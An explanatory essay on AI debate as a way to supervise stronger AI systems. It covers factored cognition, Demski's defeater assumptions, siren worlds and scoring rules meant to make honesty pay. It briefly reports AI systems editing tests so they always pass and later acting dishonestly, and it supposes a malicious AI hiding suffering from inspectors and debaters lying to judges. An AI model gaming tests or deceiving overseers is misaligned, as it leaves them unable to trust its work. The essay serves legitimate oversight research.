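# AI debate without factored cognition: what it requires and what remains unsolved

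## What is AI debate, and where does it rely on factored cognition?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge weaker than either of them decides which is right. Developers can use the verdicts to train the systems, or to check an answer before relying on it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Most of the theory since then relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into subquestions small enough for a human to handle. That hypothesis is open to doubt, and *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Abram Demski, 2020) makes a case for debate that does not depend on it.

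### A judge who cannot check the answer

Training from human feedback works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can do this. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot arm, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person could not demonstrate the task but can recognise success. Other tasks are harder still because their answers may contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, so it would need to be criticised in turn, and so on. Debate is the natural limit of this sequence.

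*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and submits a paper with its code. The project involved many choices with several plausible options. The agent may, for instance, have computed hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, then written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the whole output very hard to judge. Wrong approvals also do lasting damage, because the system learns from them. In slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and some of those systems later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

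Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) says that a solution must let an overseer reliably evaluate a system that has far more resources and whose reasoning the overseer cannot reproduce.

### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The scoring is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users need only the opening answer, because the purpose of the debate was to shape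 the systems' answers. Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind. Later work also uses weaker AI models as judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies both kinds.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose it if the debate ended there. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can add nothing that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

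Each statement in this exchange has to answer the one before it, and a debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had answered Bali with Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. So the judge hears a single line from an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, not a list of both places' merits. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot see why a master's move is good but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best.

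All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in the debate game, a claim that Irving and colleagues regard as empirical. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone.

"AI safety via debate" reports one test of the claim, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate, and with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. Without this commitment, accuracy with six pixels reached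 only 74.4%. The result supports the claim in a setting that favours honesty, since a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not show a false one, whereas debaters using ordinary language can make false statements.

### Factored cognition

Holland and colleagues describe debate as a recursive process in which the debaters reduce a difficult question to disagreements that a limited judge can resolve. This description relies on factored cognition because it presupposes that difficult questions can be reduced in this way.

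*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, an organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning for deliberation, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer. They can answer many questions in that time, but probably not one about an unfamiliar field of physics. They can do far more if they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of their own, who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Ought then supposes that each copy has 100 assistants too, and asks which questions would remain out of reach.

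If the delegation never stops, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a standard by which a very good answer is the one HCH would give. Demski is unsure that it should have this role. Amplification is a training method meant to approximate HCH. A person splits a question into subquestions, the current AI system answers them, the person combines the answers, and the system then trains on the result.

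Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Strong factored cognition is the claim that a person can correctly answer any question, either directly or by splitting it into subquestions and combining their answers. Weak factored cognition is the claim that a suitable tree of subquestions exists for any question with a correct answer. A person can verify the answers at the ends of the tree's branches directly. They can verify each of the other answers by assuming that the answers just below it are correct, and they never approve a wrong answer when those are right. The weak version doesn't specify who finds the tree. Shah added that one might derive the strong version from the weak one by letting the person search through all possible trees, but whether that counts depends on how much computation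 one allows.

An adding problem shows how a debate uses such a tree. The question is the sum of 3, 9, 4, 2, 8, 5, 1 and 7, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The tree looks like this:

```
                  39
           /              \
         18                21
       /    \            /    \
     12      6         13      8
    /  \    / \       /  \    / \
   3    9  4   2     8    5  1   7
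```

Alice, who is honest, says the total is 39, because the first four numbers add up to 18 and the last four add up to 21. The judge can check that 18 and 21 make 39. Bob claims the total is 40, so he has to dispute one of the halves. He says the last four numbers add up to 22. Alice answers that they add up to 21, because the pairs make 13 and 8. The judge checks that addition as well. Bob must now dispute a pair, and says 8 and 5 make 14. The judge adds 8 and 5, gets 13, and Alice wins.

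Bob also loses if he speaks first. To defend a false total of 40, he must give totals for the two halves that add up to 40, so at least one of them must be false. Alice points to a false one, and Bob has to split it in turn. The error moves down a level each time until it reaches a sum that the judge can do. The judge does three of the seven additions in the tree. For 1,024 numbers, the judge would do ten of 1,023. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a huge range, where the debaters keep halving the disputed stretch until one number remains for the judge to test. This example illustrates their formal result about how much a limited judge could decide if both debaters played perfectly.

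The descent works only if Bob has to attack Alice's tree, and Demski objected that Bob might refuse. Suppose Alice proves in small steps that 2+2 is 4. Bob doesn't know which step is wrong, but says one must be, because he has a proof that 2+2 is 5. He argues that 2+3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2, so 2+2 is one less than 6. If the debate now turns to Bob's argument, he can keep supporting each step with further steps like these and never reach anything the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that make each debater descend into the other's argument, and suggested exploring both arguments in parallel if necessary, which would take twice the work.

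Debates must also have a length limit, so the assumption becomes that every question has a checkable tree of at most some fixed depth. Shah thought this was presumably false.

### Who has to find the tree

The adding example does not distinguish the strong version from the weak one, because anyone who can add could have proposed its splits. The two versions differ when checking a step is much easier than knowing which step to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a part of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the argument until they disagree only about whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. A judge with basic mathematical training could settle that without knowing what the terms in the statements mean, but could never have worked out where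 to split the proof. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they do not understand.

On Shah's account, amplification needs the strong version because its training signal comes from a person who splits questions and combines the answers. If the person cannot find useful subquestions, the system has nothing good to learn from. HCH needs it for the same reason, since it consists only of people.

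Standard debate leaves the search for subquestions to the debaters, so the weak version is enough. The judge only has to recognise a correct step, even if good subquestions are superhumanly hard to find. Standard debate also requires assuming that the AI systems are powerful enough to find the whole tree or, in Shah's equivalent phrasing, that training reaches the game's sole equilibrium. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification gains the same advantage if an AI system, trained as an adversary of the one that answers, takes over asking the subquestions.

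### Reasons to doubt that questions come apart

Demski gave a counterexample showing that the weak version, as Shah first worded it, is false. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument of any size could establish it, because the evidence is gone. Shah agreed that a debate would not produce "fish", but replied that we should hope for the answer people could justify, which here is that nobody can tell from the available information. This reply saves the hypothesis by narrowing what counts as correct, but the hypothesis must still hold for every question on which people could justify an answer.

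Some of those questions require weighing many things together. Irving and colleagues worried that many judgements draw on several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one. A debater can summarise all the evidence and invite the opponent to attack any part of the summary. That works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it works in general. They had a similar worry about concepts that people use every day in ways they cannot formalise. Theoretical work has not yet resolved the difficulty. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 applies only to claims that split into subclaims, and only where the conclusion does not depend on small errors in those subclaims.

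Ought (2020) tested the idea experimentally in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could label true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims, each backed by short quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations to rebut each step. Participants who had not read the review saw one step of the argument without the others and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

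The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw a claim with no evidence performed at chance. With full trees and the best-performing settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings brought accuracy down to 55%. Participants judging the same step disagreed widely. Trees with subclaims did not clearly outperform a simpler version in which quotations supported the main claim directly.

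Some mistakes arose because short quotations could not convey what longer passages made clear. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids" and "slumming brats", who sounded like teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and no short quotation would have corrected the impression. True claims could also be hard to support with quotations. One review praised a film by spending a paragraph on the indignities its heroine puts up with. The paragraph is plainly favourable, but no single sentence in it gives much indication of the film's quality. In other cases, the subclaims sounded right together but left out the one thing the main claim needed. Participants overlooked this kind of gap in eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting. The rebutting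 expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

Ought listed many limits of the experiment. Its employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and they picked claims that suited trees of this size. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree. The trees averaged only about four steps, and Ought expected larger ones to do better. The experiment also doesn't refute weak factored cognition, which is only the claim that a good tree exists. Finding that tree is left to very capable debaters. The experiment does show how meaning can depend on a whole text and be lost in excerpts, even when the text is a one-page film review.

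### Debate without the tree

In debate without factored cognition, Demski's judge weighs whole arguments on their merits and assumes nothing in particular about whether the debaters could justify their claims if pressed. In the adding example, by contrast, the judge trusted that the first four numbers make 18 because Bob did not dispute it. The holiday debate is closer to Demski's version. The judge considers the late passport as a reason against going to Bali, and finds it convincing or does not, rather than verifying it as a separate component of the case for Bali and adding it to the rest. Some questions will still have trees of checkable parts, and debaters can use them. But the case for debate now assumes only that when an argument is bad, someone can explain to the judge what is wrong with it, not that such a tree exists.

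## What can take the place of factored cognition?

Demski's assumption that bad arguments have explainable flaws grew out of a problem about human values. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had argued that a powerful search for the future a human evaluator would like best may well find something terrible.

### Siren worlds

Suppose a superintelligent AI is secretly malicious, but its developers have confined it to designing possible future worlds. People inspect the designs, and any world they approve comes about exactly as designed. The AI can do harm only through its designs, so it will design a world that seems irresistible under inspection and put as much suffering as it can where the inspectors will never look. Armstrong called this a siren world. This is possible because a whole universe is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it. The AI can even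 plan for the inspectors' doubts, so that each doubt they follow up leaves them more convinced.

The malicious AI serves only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds for the one people would rate highest could find a siren world even if nobody meant harm. It could also favour a world with no hidden horrors in which everything exists to impress the inspectors. People in a truly happy world would not keep announcing their happiness to inspectors, so a world full of such announcements might score higher than a truly happy one. Armstrong advised searching less thoroughly, for instance by taking the first acceptable world or by choosing only among the outcomes of a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds. A siren world is unlikely to be among so few, unless one of the decisions is to switch on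 an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski treats siren worlds as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Usually the measure fails because it captures only part of what people want. Here the measure is a perfect model of a human evaluator, so in a loose sense the searchers have complete knowledge of human values. The search still goes wrong because humans cannot perfectly evaluate the options.

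### Could a disaster be impossible to explain?

Armstrong advised weakening the search. Demski instead tries to improve the evaluation, using an idea from *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019). A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards, perhaps because it contains vast numbers of tortured simulated minds. Armstrong first argues that some hellworlds must be impossible to describe to people, because people can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and far fewer without their values changing. A commenter asks whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture and keep the same values. An AI that tried to make its hellworld too complex to describe could presumably succeed.

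Armstrong then imagines a trustworthy AI, one that always speaks in a way that increases people's understanding, and thinks it could at least summarise what is wrong with such a world. Human values are incomplete and changeable, so anyone who calls a world bad needs some procedure for working out what those values are. The AI could name the value that the world violates and explain which part of the procedure led to it. If this were impossible, it would be hard to see how the world violated human values at all, since those values come from humans.

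This hypothesis is hard to test with examples. In the comments on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, one person imagined a form of suffering worse than anything on Earth, felt only by animals and by people who cannot speak. Everyone else would seem to lead a normal, happy life. The reply was that the commenter had just described it. The same commenter then suggested bad art, which people can recognise as bad without being able to formally explain why. The reply, less confident this time, was that this was exactly the sort of case to worry about.

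Demski uses "defeater" to mean an explanation of why a proposal is bad. If people had a reliable source of defeaters, they could pick the option they liked best among those without a defeater, and nothing could go too badly wrong. The guarantee might cover only sufficiently bad options, depending on the wording of the hypothesis. Defeaters would keep people from accepting a terrible option but would not help them find a good one they had overlooked. Demski considers the hypothesis a sensible conjecture, neither clearly true nor clearly false.

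Armstrong's reasoning is of limited help to debate because it starts from an AI that people can trust. If such an AI announced that a world was an indescribable hellworld, people would have good reason to believe it. Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could build such an AI, and thought that anyone who did would probably have solved AI safety already. A judge in a debate cannot take either side's word for anything, so a defeater has to persuade the judge by its content.

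### Defeaters of defeaters

Developers cannot get reliable defeaters just by training an AI to argue against proposals. The AI would learn to make whatever objections convince the judge, and a clever enough system could find a convincing objection to almost anything. This would be the siren-world problem again, with arguments in place of worlds, and developers have no independent record of which objections are sound. Current proposals face the same difficulty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes debate as using another superhuman system to point out flaws in an AI system's outputs.

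Demski therefore also assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too. Suppose someone finds a $100 bill and asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might soon have to move, perhaps to a flat that does not allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The objection persuades the judge. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also persuades the judge, and the second AI concedes. The worry about moving was a false defeater. It had seemed decisive, and the judge learned otherwise only because a good reply existed and the first AI made it.

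With the additions that Demski made in the comments, the assumptions are these:

1. Every sufficiently bad proposal has a defeater.
2. Every bad argument has a defeater. This includes any bad argument that a debater offers as a defeater, however far into the debate.
3. At least one defeater of each bad argument is itself a good argument.
4. No good argument has a defeater that is itself good.

All four are based on a picture of how judges fail. Demski imagines a judge who is choosing a short route for a travelling salesman and could easily check the length of any route. But whenever the AI uses a word such as "democratic" or "peaceful", the judge approves the route without checking. The example is deliberately absurd, though Demski says experiments have found similar effects. The hope is that a judge like this will correct the error once someone explains it well enough.

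The assumptions do not guarantee that every correct answer has a convincing argument for it, or that the judge can divide a question into parts. They also allow a good argument to fall to a false defeater, at least for a while. They concern only whether defeaters exist, not whether the debaters can find them. Demski uses "bad" for manipulative arguments, which look valid to a person on first reading, but admits that the sense in which they are bad is not really specified.

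Demski supports the recursive assumption by asking what it would mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. Armstrong's version of this question was stronger because it was about human values, which come from humans, so a violation of them that nobody could ever explain to a human sounds like a contradiction. But whether an argument about plasma physics is sound depends on how plasmas behave, and the judge may be unable to understand why it fails. We could define a bad argument as one the judge would reject after hearing the best explanation of its faults. That would make the assumption true by definition, but debate would then protect judges only from mistakes they can recognise.

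### Explaining a flaw to someone who cannot see it

A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objected that a defeater must do more than describe a flaw, because the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. Suppose a critic says that a company's profit forecast counts the same sales twice. Any judge can understand the complaint, but seeing that it is true may take days of reading accounts, while the other debater insists that it is false. Armstrong's reasoning gives some grounds for expecting that a description of the flaw exists, but none for expecting the judge to recognise that it applies. Demski has to assume both, since an explanation defeats an argument only if it convinces the judge. This is a much stronger assumption than the hypothesis about hellworlds, and the commenter saw no reason to think it holds in general.

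Another commenter looked for evidence in ordinary people's arguments about questions easy enough for an informed onlooker to know who is right. One example was the claim that nobody can explain where the universe comes from without God. The commenter considers this a bad argument, but thinks that seeing why requires understanding the difference between what feels simple to a person and what is simple in the formal sense used in statements of Occam's razor. On this view, God only sounds like a simple hypothesis. Few people could learn that distinction in a conversation on the street. Usually, a sceptic replies that God does not explain the universe's origin either, and the believer answers that God created it. Asked who created God, the believer says that God has always existed, and the sceptic asks why the universe could not have always existed. Both sides have plenty of short, plausible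 replies, and the exchange does not resolve the disagreement.

The commenter's general point does not depend on this example. Many people would deny that the argument is bad, and nobody had trained the people in the street to debate well or rewarded them for honesty. But refuting a misleading argument often takes longer than making it, and that may be true however clever the debaters are. There may also be more lies than truths available, which would give a liar more to choose from. Demski's assumption could be correct in all these cases because an explanation exists, but still be useless if the explanation takes a year's course in philosophy. So debate needs defeaters short enough for the judge to follow in the time available.

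Each rebuttal could take longer than the argument it answers. A third commenter imagined a debate in which one side argues for ten minutes, the other rebuts this in twenty, the first replies in forty, and so on. At that rate the tenth speech would last more than 85 hours. Each speech concedes that the previous one is right in most cases, but describes an exception and explains why the earlier speeches sounded convincing. The judge would find each speech persuasive and could not tell whether the next one would reverse the verdict again.

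The commenter who described the street argument also proposed a thought experiment. Someone who knows quantum mechanics only from popular science has a week to prepare for a mathematical test on it. They can consult two superintelligent AI systems, but they don't know which one is trying to raise their score and which is trying to lower it. The commenter expects them to do badly, because they won't be able to reach correct conclusions if half of what they have learned is subtly and deliberately wrong. The commenter added that people can often see through nonsense today because other people made it up, but AI systems might produce nonsense that nobody could see through.

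This case is harder than a debate in one respect. The student has to learn a whole subject and then use it alone, whereas a judge decides one question while both sides are still there to correct each other. The difference is smaller when the question is technical, because the judge also has to learn some of the subject during the debate, from the same two teachers.

Debate could also fail to prevent a disaster even if the judge never made a mistake. If people ask "Should we enact this policy?", any terrible consequence is a reason to answer no. But they may ask a trained system something narrower, such as how much the policy would improve some statistic. The true answer might be "a great deal", and the opposing debater would find no flaw in it. The harm would come up only if the debaters had a reason to challenge the question itself, by saying that the statistic would improve but something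 more important would suffer. Better instructions may help. Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding the most useful true statement, which leaves the judge free to reward a warning about side effects. People would still have to ask for such warnings and act on them.

### Why some good arguments must be unanswerable

Shah considered a worst case in which every bad argument has a defeater, as Demski assumes, but every good argument has a false defeater. Whatever one debater says, the other can then find a reply that convinces the judge, so a debater who looked only at what wins would see no difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Shah concluded that, in this case, no way of scoring debates by the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only stable strategy.

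The problem disappears if some good arguments have no defeaters, not even false ones. One can then start from these arguments and work backwards. In the kitten example, nobody has an answer to the point about Sally, so it stands. It defeats the worry about moving, which was the only objection to buying a kitten, so that suggestion stands too. If every argument in the chain had a convincing reply, there would be nowhere to start. The chain also has to end before the debate does. Shah argued that if it always ends in time, the honest debater gets the last word and wins.

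Demski was reluctant to assume that any argument is unanswerable. A search through all possible text might well find something that would talk a person out of any belief, and Demski had no strong reason to believe that humans are less vulnerable than this. Demski preferred to assume only that false defeaters are harder to find than true ones. On this view, debaters in training would usually lie badly at first, and honest replies would expose them. A system that had learned to be honest might then stay honest even if lying well would be rewarded more, because it would have to learn to lie well in one small training step.

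Shah agreed that one could argue for debate in this way, but the case would then depend on what debaters find during training rather than on what the best possible debaters would do. Demski said that spelling this out had somewhat reduced their confidence in debate, because it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions about training. As an alternative, Shah mentioned that developers could tell the AI systems which arguments are good by some means other than debate. Developers who could do that reliably would need debate much less.

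### Is this factored cognition under another name?

Shah initially thought that Demski had not done without factored cognition at all. Shah proposed to build the checkable tree that the weak version requires out of defeaters. For the kitten, it would look like this:

```
Should I buy a kitten?  YES
|
|-- Best objection?  "You may have to move."       [on trust]
|-- Does it seem decisive?  YES                    [judge checks]
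|-- Does it survive every reply?  NO
    |
    |-- Best reply?  "Sally would take it."        [on trust]
    |-- Does it seem decisive?  YES                [judge checks]
    |-- Does it survive every reply?  YES
        |
        |-- Best reply?  NONE                      [on trust]
```

A longer chain of objections and replies would make a deeper tree of the same kind. Shah argued that if every dishonest argument has a defeater that the debaters can find, then every question with a correct answer has a tree like this. Demski's assumption would then imply weak factored cognition, so it could hardly serve as an alternative.

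Demski objected that nobody could verify the entries marked "on trust", although weak factored cognition requires it. Verifying that an objection is the best one available, or that no reply exists, would require knowing everything that perfect debaters might have said. Shah answered that the entries would be true if the debaters were perfect, and proposed a variant of the hypothesis in which they count as verified automatically. Demski later accepted that this made some sense. Someone with access to perfect debaters can infer that an objection does not exist if the debaters never made it. But the tree is then only as reliable as the debaters, whereas the judge could check every sum at the bottom of the adding tree without help.

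A more serious difficulty was that a correct answer may have no good argument to support it. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch one day and no evidence of it survives. If one debater answers "fish", the other can object that the first has given no reason to believe this. The objection is good and has no defeater, so "fish" fails in the defeater tree even though it is true. Shah's construction assumed that any objection to a correct answer must be bad and therefore have a defeater, but Demski's assumption provides defeaters only for bad arguments.

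Shah then realised that they had been using "honest answer" to mean one that people can justify with arguments that eventually have no defeaters. Demski agreed that the tree exists for such answers, but thought this had little to do with factored cognition, which is supposed to cover much more. The adding example shows the difference, because no single remark could expose Bob's false total to the judge. Demski pointed out that if "honest" meant "supported by a checkable tree", then assuming a defeater for every dishonest argument would mean assuming that one remark can always expose an error anywhere in a tree, which is implausible.

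Demski's second counterexample concerns problems that require exploring an enormous number of possibilities, such as working out who wins a complicated board game if both sides play perfectly. HCH, the idealised tree of human helpers, could presumably solve such problems, but Demski saw no reason to expect the same of a debate based on defeaters. The debater with the right answer might be unable to give the judge enough reason to believe it.

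Shah eventually withdrew the claim that Demski's assumption implies weak factored cognition, and agreed that the main points of their discussion had little to do with it. Demski also partly conceded a separate disagreement about how to score debates. Demski's crux remained whether people can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument.

### Harth's idealised debate

A result from the same period seems at first to contradict this. In a series of posts on the factored cognition hypothesis, introduced by *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) defined an idealised debate and proved that an honest debater can always win it if and only if every question has a tree of explanations that the judge can check.

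Harth's game has two debaters, both as capable as possible. The first states an answer and explains it with a list of further statements. The list always includes the statement that the others together imply the answer, so anyone who doubts the answer must doubt something on the list. The second debater points to one of these statements but makes no arguments. The first then either explains that statement in the same way or stops. When the first debater stops, it wins if the judge can confidently verify the last statement the second pointed to. Otherwise, the second debater wins.

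Harth gives each statement s a difficulty d(s) for a particular judge, scaled so that the judge can verify any true statement with a difficulty of 1 or less. The first debater's plan is a tree T, which specifies how they would explain each statement if asked. The second debater chooses a path down the tree and will choose the one that ends in the most difficult statement. Knowing this, the first debater picks the tree whose most difficult ending is as easy as possible. An honest first debater can therefore win when

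```
min over trees T  [ max over endings s of T  d(s) ]  ≤  1
```

We can also describe the answers that meet this condition using a series of sets. D0 is the set of statements that the judge can verify directly. D1 contains these and every statement that one can explain using only statements in D0, D2 adds whatever one can explain using D1, and so on. Harth's theorem is that the honest debater can win exactly when the answer belongs to one of these sets. In the adding example, "3 and 9 make 12" is in D0. The total of the first four numbers is in D1, because sums of two numbers are enough to explain it. The total of all eight is in D2.

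The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. If each statement in an explanation has a winning tree of depth k or less, joining these trees under the answer makes a winning tree of depth at most k + 1. Conversely, removing the top of a winning tree leaves a smaller winning tree for each statement just below it.

The theorem covers when honesty can win, but leaves open whether lying could win too. To study lying, Harth assumes that an explanation of a false statement must contain at least one false statement. The second debater can always point to one, so the debate ends on a false statement, and the liar wins only if the judge verifies it by mistake. That sounds very unlikely for a simple statement, although the liar does all the talking and the second debater can only point, so it cannot warn the judge of a trick. Harth suspected that running exactly these rules with powerful AI systems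 would lead to disaster. Stricter rules allow more to be proved about the game, but they leave the second debater less able to protect the judge.

In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah cited Harth's result as a derivation of weak factored cognition from the requirement that honesty should win. The derivation is sound for Harth's game, where debaters can defend an answer only by breaking it into smaller statements, and the judge decides by verifying one of them. An answer therefore loses if it has no tree of statements the judge can check. Demski's debaters can attack an argument as a whole, so they don't need a tree, but every bad argument must have a defeater, which Harth's game does not require.

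The two also differ about what debate is for. A debater who correctly says that Plato had fish for lunch loses under either set of rules. By Harth's standard this is a failure, because the honest debater should have won. Demski would not call it a failure, because on Demski's view the aim is to keep bad arguments from misleading the judge, and none did.

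## Which scoring rules make honesty the best strategy?

Demski assumes that someone can always explain to the judge what is wrong with a bad argument. A debater will give that explanation only if the rules make it worthwhile. The rules must also give a debater who has run out of honest replies a reason to concede rather than invent another objection. Under the usual rule, the judge names one winner at the end, which gives a losing debater no reason to concede.

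### The last-word problem

Suppose the winner of a debate scores +1, the loser scores −1, and a clever debater can find a false defeater for any argument. One debater has defended a bad answer, the opponent has explained the flaw, and no honest reply is left. Conceding guarantees a loss, but a false defeater wins the judge back until the opponent answers it. The debater can then offer another, so whoever speaks last wins.

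If the debate stops after each statement with probability p, the debater who is about to speak will have the last word with probability

```
p + (1 − p)²p + (1 − p)⁴p + ...  =  1 / (2 − p)
```

When p is 10%, this comes to 53%. A debater with a bad answer and an endless supply of false defeaters therefore does about as well as one with a good answer. Even when false defeaters are hard to find, the debater with the bad answer does better by continuing to argue than by conceding. If it finds one only half the time and its opponent refutes every one, it still wins about 8% of these debates, while conceding would win none.

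Demski considered keeping the scoring zero-sum but applying it to every statement, so that each convincing defeater takes one point from the opponent. This doesn't discourage lying, because a false defeater earns a point that the debater only gives back if the opponent refutes it. At worst, lying leaves the debater's score unchanged. If the debate stops before the refutation, or the opponent misses the flaw, the liar keeps the point.

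### Demski's rules

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed a game in which lies do cost something:

1. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns.
2. After each statement, the debate stops with some probability. It also ends when neither debater has anything to add.
3. The judge rules on each statement straight away. The only question is whether it seems to defeat the previous argument, assuming that nothing will defeat it in turn.
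4. A debater who makes a convincing defeater scores +1, and the opponent scores −2.
5. A debater may concede at any point. Conceding scores 0, and so does saying something unconvincing.

Points add up over the whole debate. In the example of the person who finds a $100 bill, the scores run as follows:

| Statement | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI suggests a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| The second AI objects that the person may have to move, and suggests doughnuts | −2 | +1 |
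| The first AI replies that Sally would take the kitten and colleagues would not eat the doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
| The second AI concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The second AI would have finished on 0 if it had accepted the kitten at once, so its false defeater lost it a point. Once it has lost two points, it gains nothing by continuing to argue, because the possible rewards and penalties for the next statement are the same whatever the score. In a debate with a single winner, by contrast, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble. The rules are not entirely fair, because the first AI also finishes on −1 even though its suggestion survived.

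### When lying pays

Suppose a debater can make a statement that will convince the judge. It earns one point immediately. The debate then continues with probability 1 − p, and if it does, the opponent refutes the statement with probability r, which costs the debater two points. On average, the statement is worth

```
1 − 2(1 − p)r
```

Conceding scores 0, so a debater who wants points should speak whenever this value is positive. With a penalty of one point, the value would be 1 − (1 − p)r. The table compares the two penalties when p is 10%.

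| Chance that the opponent refutes the statement | Value with a penalty of 1 | Value with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.80 |

With a penalty of 1, lying beats conceding even when the opponent is certain to expose the lie, because the debate might stop first. Demski therefore chose a penalty of 2, which makes conceding better once r is above 56%. The larger penalty works only if debates usually continue, since at p = 50% even a lie that the opponent would certainly refute breaks even.

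The same formula covers true objections, with r now standing for the chance that the opponent answers with a false defeater. Suppose both debaters are honest and good at spotting lies. A true objection is then worth a full point because the opponent concedes, while a false one is worth −0.80 because the opponent refutes it. Neither debater can gain by switching to lies, so this is an honest equilibrium. Demski pointed out that it exists even if every argument has a false defeater, since honest debaters don't use them.

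Real debaters in training will be somewhere between these extremes. Honesty then pays best if the chance of refutation is below 56% for true objections and above 56% for false ones. Changing the penalty moves this threshold. For a penalty of c points it is

```
1 / (c(1 − p))
```

A penalty of 4 moves it to 28%, and a penalty of 10 moves it to 11%. Larger penalties deter lies that an opponent would catch only occasionally, but they also deter true objections that an opponent could occasionally persuade the judge to reject. Developers would have to find a penalty that puts this percentage between the chance that a lie is caught and the chance that a true objection is rejected, and both chances vary from one question to the next.

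Demski did a rougher version of this calculation that allows for statements the judge may not find convincing. Speaking is worthwhile if the chance of winning one point is more than twice the chance of losing two points. Demski concluded that lying should be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and ideally much harder. For a general guarantee, the easiest lie would have to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true refutation, which is a demanding condition.

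Both honesty and lying can become self-reinforcing. If lying is hard and rare, an honest debater can object without much fear of a false reply, and more honest objections make lying riskier still. Lying becomes safe, however, if refuting lies is hard and debaters rarely try. Demski thought the analysis somewhat favoured honesty, provided the judge can tell truth from lies with some reliability.

### How a liar can silence an honest opponent

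Shah objected that under these rules an honest debater may concede instead of objecting. Suppose the first AI tells the person to spend the $100 on lottery tickets. The second AI can explain why this is a bad idea, but it expects a 70% chance that the first AI will find a slick reply. With p at 10%, the honest objection has an expected score of 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.26, so the second AI concedes, and the judge, hearing no objection, approves the lottery tickets.

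Zero-sum scoring would have worked better here because a debater who concedes loses, so the second AI has nothing to lose by objecting and might win. Shah considered the second AI's silence worse than the stubborn arguing that Demski's rules were meant to prevent. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and that the opponent's chance of finding a false defeater would have to be below 50% in every case.

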